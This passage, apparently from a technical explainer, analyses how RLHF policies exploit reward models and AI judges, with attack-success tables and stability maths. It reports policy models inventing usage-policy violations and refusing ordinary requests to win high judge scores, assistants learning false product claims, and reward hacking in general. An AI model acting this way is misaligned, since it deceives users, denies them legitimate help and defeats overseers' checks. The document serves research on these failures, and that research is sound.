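But frequent labels did not guarantee stable training. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, even with a labeller whose standards never changed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. The constant contains no information about quality, so a shortage of labels probably did not cause the collapse.

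### How many corrections a policy needs

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt debated online whether fresh labels can keep up with a policy that exploits its reward model. Greenblatt argued that the reward model only has to be accurate enough on what the current policy writes, not on every possible output. Each batch of labels allows a little more training before the developer collects another. On this view, a flawed reward model mainly means the developer needs more labels, and RLHF degrades gracefully. Greenblatt also thought that RLHF already used labels efficiently enough, and that larger models were making it more efficient.

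The Jacobian partly supports him, because accuracy on the policy's current outputs is enough to remove the coupling.

Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought RLHF could need far too many labels. The number might grow exponentially if people have to correct most errors individually, but only linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction. For example, if 20 superficial features of an answer can each mislead the reward model, correcting every combination separately takes about a million corrections, compared with 20 for correcting each feature once. Gleave pointed out that other models were still vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, and he saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF should work better. He expected the shortage of labels to become serious when developers use RLHF to teach new abilities, because that takes much more training than bringing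 out existing ones.

He also worried that until a correction arrives, training rewards the bad behaviour and might strengthen some part of the model that works against the developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might only train it to fool the training process. Greenblatt did not see why exploiting a reward model's errors would be dangerous. He expected it only to make the policy somewhat less useful, and thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix it early.

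As a precaution, Gleave suggested that the developer train the policy against the current reward model, collect labels on the result, return the policy to its last checkpoint, and retrain it against the corrected reward model. This repeats until the labellers approve, so the policy the developer keeps has never earned reward for behaviour the labellers rejected. The number of extra labels needed would also indicate how serious the reward model's flaws are.

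Wolf and colleagues' restarts come close to this procedure. Their continued policies did not recover, which supports Gleave's view that a temporarily wrong reward can do lasting damage. But the policies in that experiment lost quality and variety, which is much less alarming than learned concealment.

### Finding the errors before the policy does

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors in advance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They tried this on three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks as real errors. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to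 answers without punctuation.

They then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. No person labelled the new pairs. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find errors. Policies trained against the improved reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

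A small number of pairs was enough to stop the attacker, which is encouraging because it suggests that each correction covered many similar answers. But adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike. The search also misses any answer that both reward models overrate, and developers need outside judgement most for those errors.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested a wider range of attacks. Three of the attacks edited a rejected response, up to 512 times, until it outscored the response that labellers had chosen. A fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeded if the score rose. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on several kinds of attack at once. Each failed attack is counted as 512 edits in the average.

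| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Adversarially trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% succeed, 98 edits | 62.7% succeed, 276 edits |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% succeed, 94 edits | 64.7% succeed, 272 edits |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99.3% succeed, 49 edits | 97.0% succeed, 83 edits |
| An unrelated sentence | 2.33% succeed | 0.03% succeed |

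Training therefore made the reward model harder to fool, but a persistent attacker still usually succeeded. Corrections generalised unevenly. Training on simple edits gave good protection against gradient-guided swaps. Training on small disturbances to the model's internal representation of words gave less protection against either kind of attack, and none against inserted sentences. The evidence falls between Gleave's two cases, since a correction can fix one family of errors without fixing another.

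The benefit carried over to RLHF, though it was small. Policies trained against the more robust reward models drifted less from the reference policy. An AI judge preferred their responses in about 46% of direct comparisons with policies trained against the ordinary reward model, and preferred the ordinary model's policies in 39% to 43%.

Neither study counted how many human labels adversarial training saves. Knowing that number would settle Gleave and Greenblatt's disagreement. A developer could find it by running the refit loop with both kinds of reward model and counting the labels each needs to reach the same true score.

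### Labellers who are consistently fooled

More labels help only if the labels are right. If some answers fool labellers every time, U(y) is fixed but differs from what people would want on reflection. With a reward model that accurately fits U(y), the loop can still converge without cycling, but it converges on the wrong behaviour, and new labels don't correct this because they repeat the same error.

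In 2024, theoretical work by Leon Lang and colleagues suggested that RLHF could teach an assistant to deceive people when they cannot fully observe what it does. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, studied the problem in language models later that year.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used a simulated shop to measure the gap between approval and benefit. The assistant can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to the lowest available. When training rewarded the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell below zero.

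Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on the customer's immediate satisfaction and another on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the customer during training, but they then compared the two assistants in a test with 200 people.

| Average result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
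|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem. Changing the question the labellers answered helped. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant cannot earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

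In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what the assistants had learned to say. When an 8-billion-parameter model had no information about whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The group also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

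These results show that people can approve of harmful advice, but they don't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such advice. The simulated customer may have been easier to mislead than a trained labeller, and the shop put honesty at a disadvantage by hiding the facts from the rater.

### Labels that change with the policy

Labellers might also change their standards as they see more of the policy's answers. Write U_θ(y) for a score that depends on the current policy as well as on the answer. A change in θ then affects both the mix of answers and the scores that labellers give them. With U_θ in place of U, differentiating the reward model's squared-error update with respect to θ gives the coupling block

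c = −E_θ[(r_φ − U_θ) ∇_φ r_φ (∇_θ log π_θ)ᵀ] + E_θ[∇_φ r_φ (∂U_θ/∂θ)ᵀ]

The expression before the plus sign is the old coupling, which vanishes when the reward model is exact. The expression after it does not include the reward model's error, so it remains even if the reward model predicts every label perfectly. A reward model that learns from comparisons is affected by changes in how labellers rank answers, but not by labellers becoming more generous or more severe towards all answers equally.

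Suppose each player has one parameter, and labellers change their scores in proportion to how much more often the policy writes an answer:

∂U_θ(y)/∂θ = k · ∂log π_θ(y)/∂θ

When k is positive, the policy wins labellers over to whatever it does more of. When k is negative, they grow wary of it. With an exact reward model, the new term equals k times the other coupling entry b, so bc = kb², and the condition for rotation becomes

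(a − d)² + 4kb² < 0

A negative k causes rotation if it is large enough in magnitude to outweigh the difference between a and d. A positive k never causes rotation, but if a and d are both negative, the loop diverges once kb² exceeds ad.

When k = −1, c equals −b, which is the coupling of a zero-sum game. An ideal GAN discriminator has k = −1 because its raw score for an output is log p_data(y) − log p_θ(y), which falls by as much as log p_θ(y) rises. Labellers who give lower scores to whatever the policy does more often can therefore make the refit loop behave like a GAN, even when the reward model fits their labels perfectly.

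For a numerical example, let y measure how confident an answer sounds. The policy draws y from a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1, the reference policy has mean 0, and β is 1. Labellers give 1 + k(θ − 1) points for each unit of confidence, and the reward model φ·y learns from differences in score:

dθ/dt = φ − θ and dφ/dt = 1 + k(θ − 1) − φ

The loop has a fixed point at θ = φ = 1 for every k, and the eigenvalues there are −1 ± √k. The last column of the table covers the case where the developer instead refits the reward model completely and then trains the policy to its optimum. Each such round multiplies the policy's distance from the fixed point by k.

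| k | Eigenvalues | Small steps | Full training in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.41, −2.41 | Runaway | Distance doubles in the same direction |
| 0.5 | about −0.29, −1.71 | Slow return without circling | Distance halves |
| 0 | −1, −1 | Return without circling | Arrives in one round |
| −0.5 | about −1 ± 0.71i | Strongly damped spiral | Overshoots by half as much each time |
| −1 | −1 ± i | Strongly damped spiral | Alternates for ever |
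| −2 | about −1 ± 1.41i | Damped spiral | Overshoots by twice as much each time |

In this example, the cycling always dies out with small steps but can persist with full training. At k = −1, the policy alternates between too much and too little confidence, even though each reward model matches the latest labels exactly. For other strengths of the KL penalty, the multiplier is k/β, so with β = 0.1 the policy keeps alternating even if labellers' standards shift by only a tenth of a point per unit of θ.

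Delay makes cycling more likely. If labellers' standards approach their new level at a rate of 1 instead of changing immediately, the small-step loop also becomes unstable when k is below −8.

The shopping experiment suggests how labellers might become wary. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings lowered their average score from 3.74 to 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. If the same people labelled the next round, they might mark down reassuring answers from the start. But if they saw only the conversations, they might come to expect confident answers and rate them higher. The experiment measured how people revised their opinion of a single purchase, so it can't be used to estimate k.

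A developer could estimate k by including the same pairs of old answers in every labelling round. If labellers' preferences within those pairs change, their standards have changed, since the answers are the same. A second group of labellers could judge only the old pairs, without ever seeing the policy's new outputs. Comparing the two groups would separate the policy's influence from any general change in taste.

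### AI judges as the label source

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human labellers. If the judging model and its instructions stay the same, its standards cannot drift with the policy, and k is zero. But the policy can still learn to produce answers that the judge rates too highly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the label source. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained policies against those judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies showed ordinary overoptimisation, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies came to earn very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well.

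Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that this apparent success came from a trick. The policy models refused requests for breaking a usage policy, which they invented to fit the request, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing questions, a policy model with 8 billion parameters beat the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and special formatting to the judge's instructions to prevent such manipulation.

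Fresh labels would not have helped, because gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the labels, rated the bad answers highly. The more accurate reward models did more harm in this respect because they reproduced this error well enough for the policies to exploit it. A reward model can therefore meet Greenblatt's condition of being accurate on the policy's current outputs even when those outputs are useless.

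Testing judges on ordinary answers gives little warning of what will happen when a policy is trained against them. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b than in the policies they produced. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the combined verdict of two AI judges matched human annotations on 92% of the examples checked. That is good enough for many measurements, but training against such judges could push a policy towards the kinds of answer in the other 8%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy exploits, so that developers can screen judges before training.

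Another defence is to take part of the reward from something other than the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. The model learned to exploit the AI judge by praising itself, so the paper bases a fraction of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which the judge's biases cannot affect. Such a check would also help when the judge's standards move. If it supplied half of the reward in the confidence example, the policy would respond only half as strongly to the judge, and the multiplier for each round would fall from k to k/2. With k = 1.5, the multiplier would be 0.75, and the judge would no longer cause a runaway.

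The judge's standards can shift when developers update it together with the policy. Training the judge on answers it has already approved would tend to make k positive, while training it to detect the policy's latest exploits would tend to make k negative. If one network serves as both judge and policy, every policy update also changes the judge, and the developer may not know which way the standards have shifted.

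*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models for chemistry, avoids this problem by freezing the judge. It argues that updating the judge would change the policy's target during training and make any improvement harder to attribute. It still calls joint training a promising next step, using either alternating updates or a slow-moving average of the judge's weights. However, a slow average would add a delay that makes cycling more likely when k is strongly negative.

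*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports that training three interacting roles together, including a judge, kept improving performance for more than 250 steps without collapsing. R-Zero, an earlier system without this design, reported improvement over only 45 steps for the model that solved problems and 15 for the one that set them. The longer run is evidence against a rapid runaway, but the judge's standards could still change gradually while performance rises. Having each saved version of the judge score the same fixed set of answers would reveal such a change.
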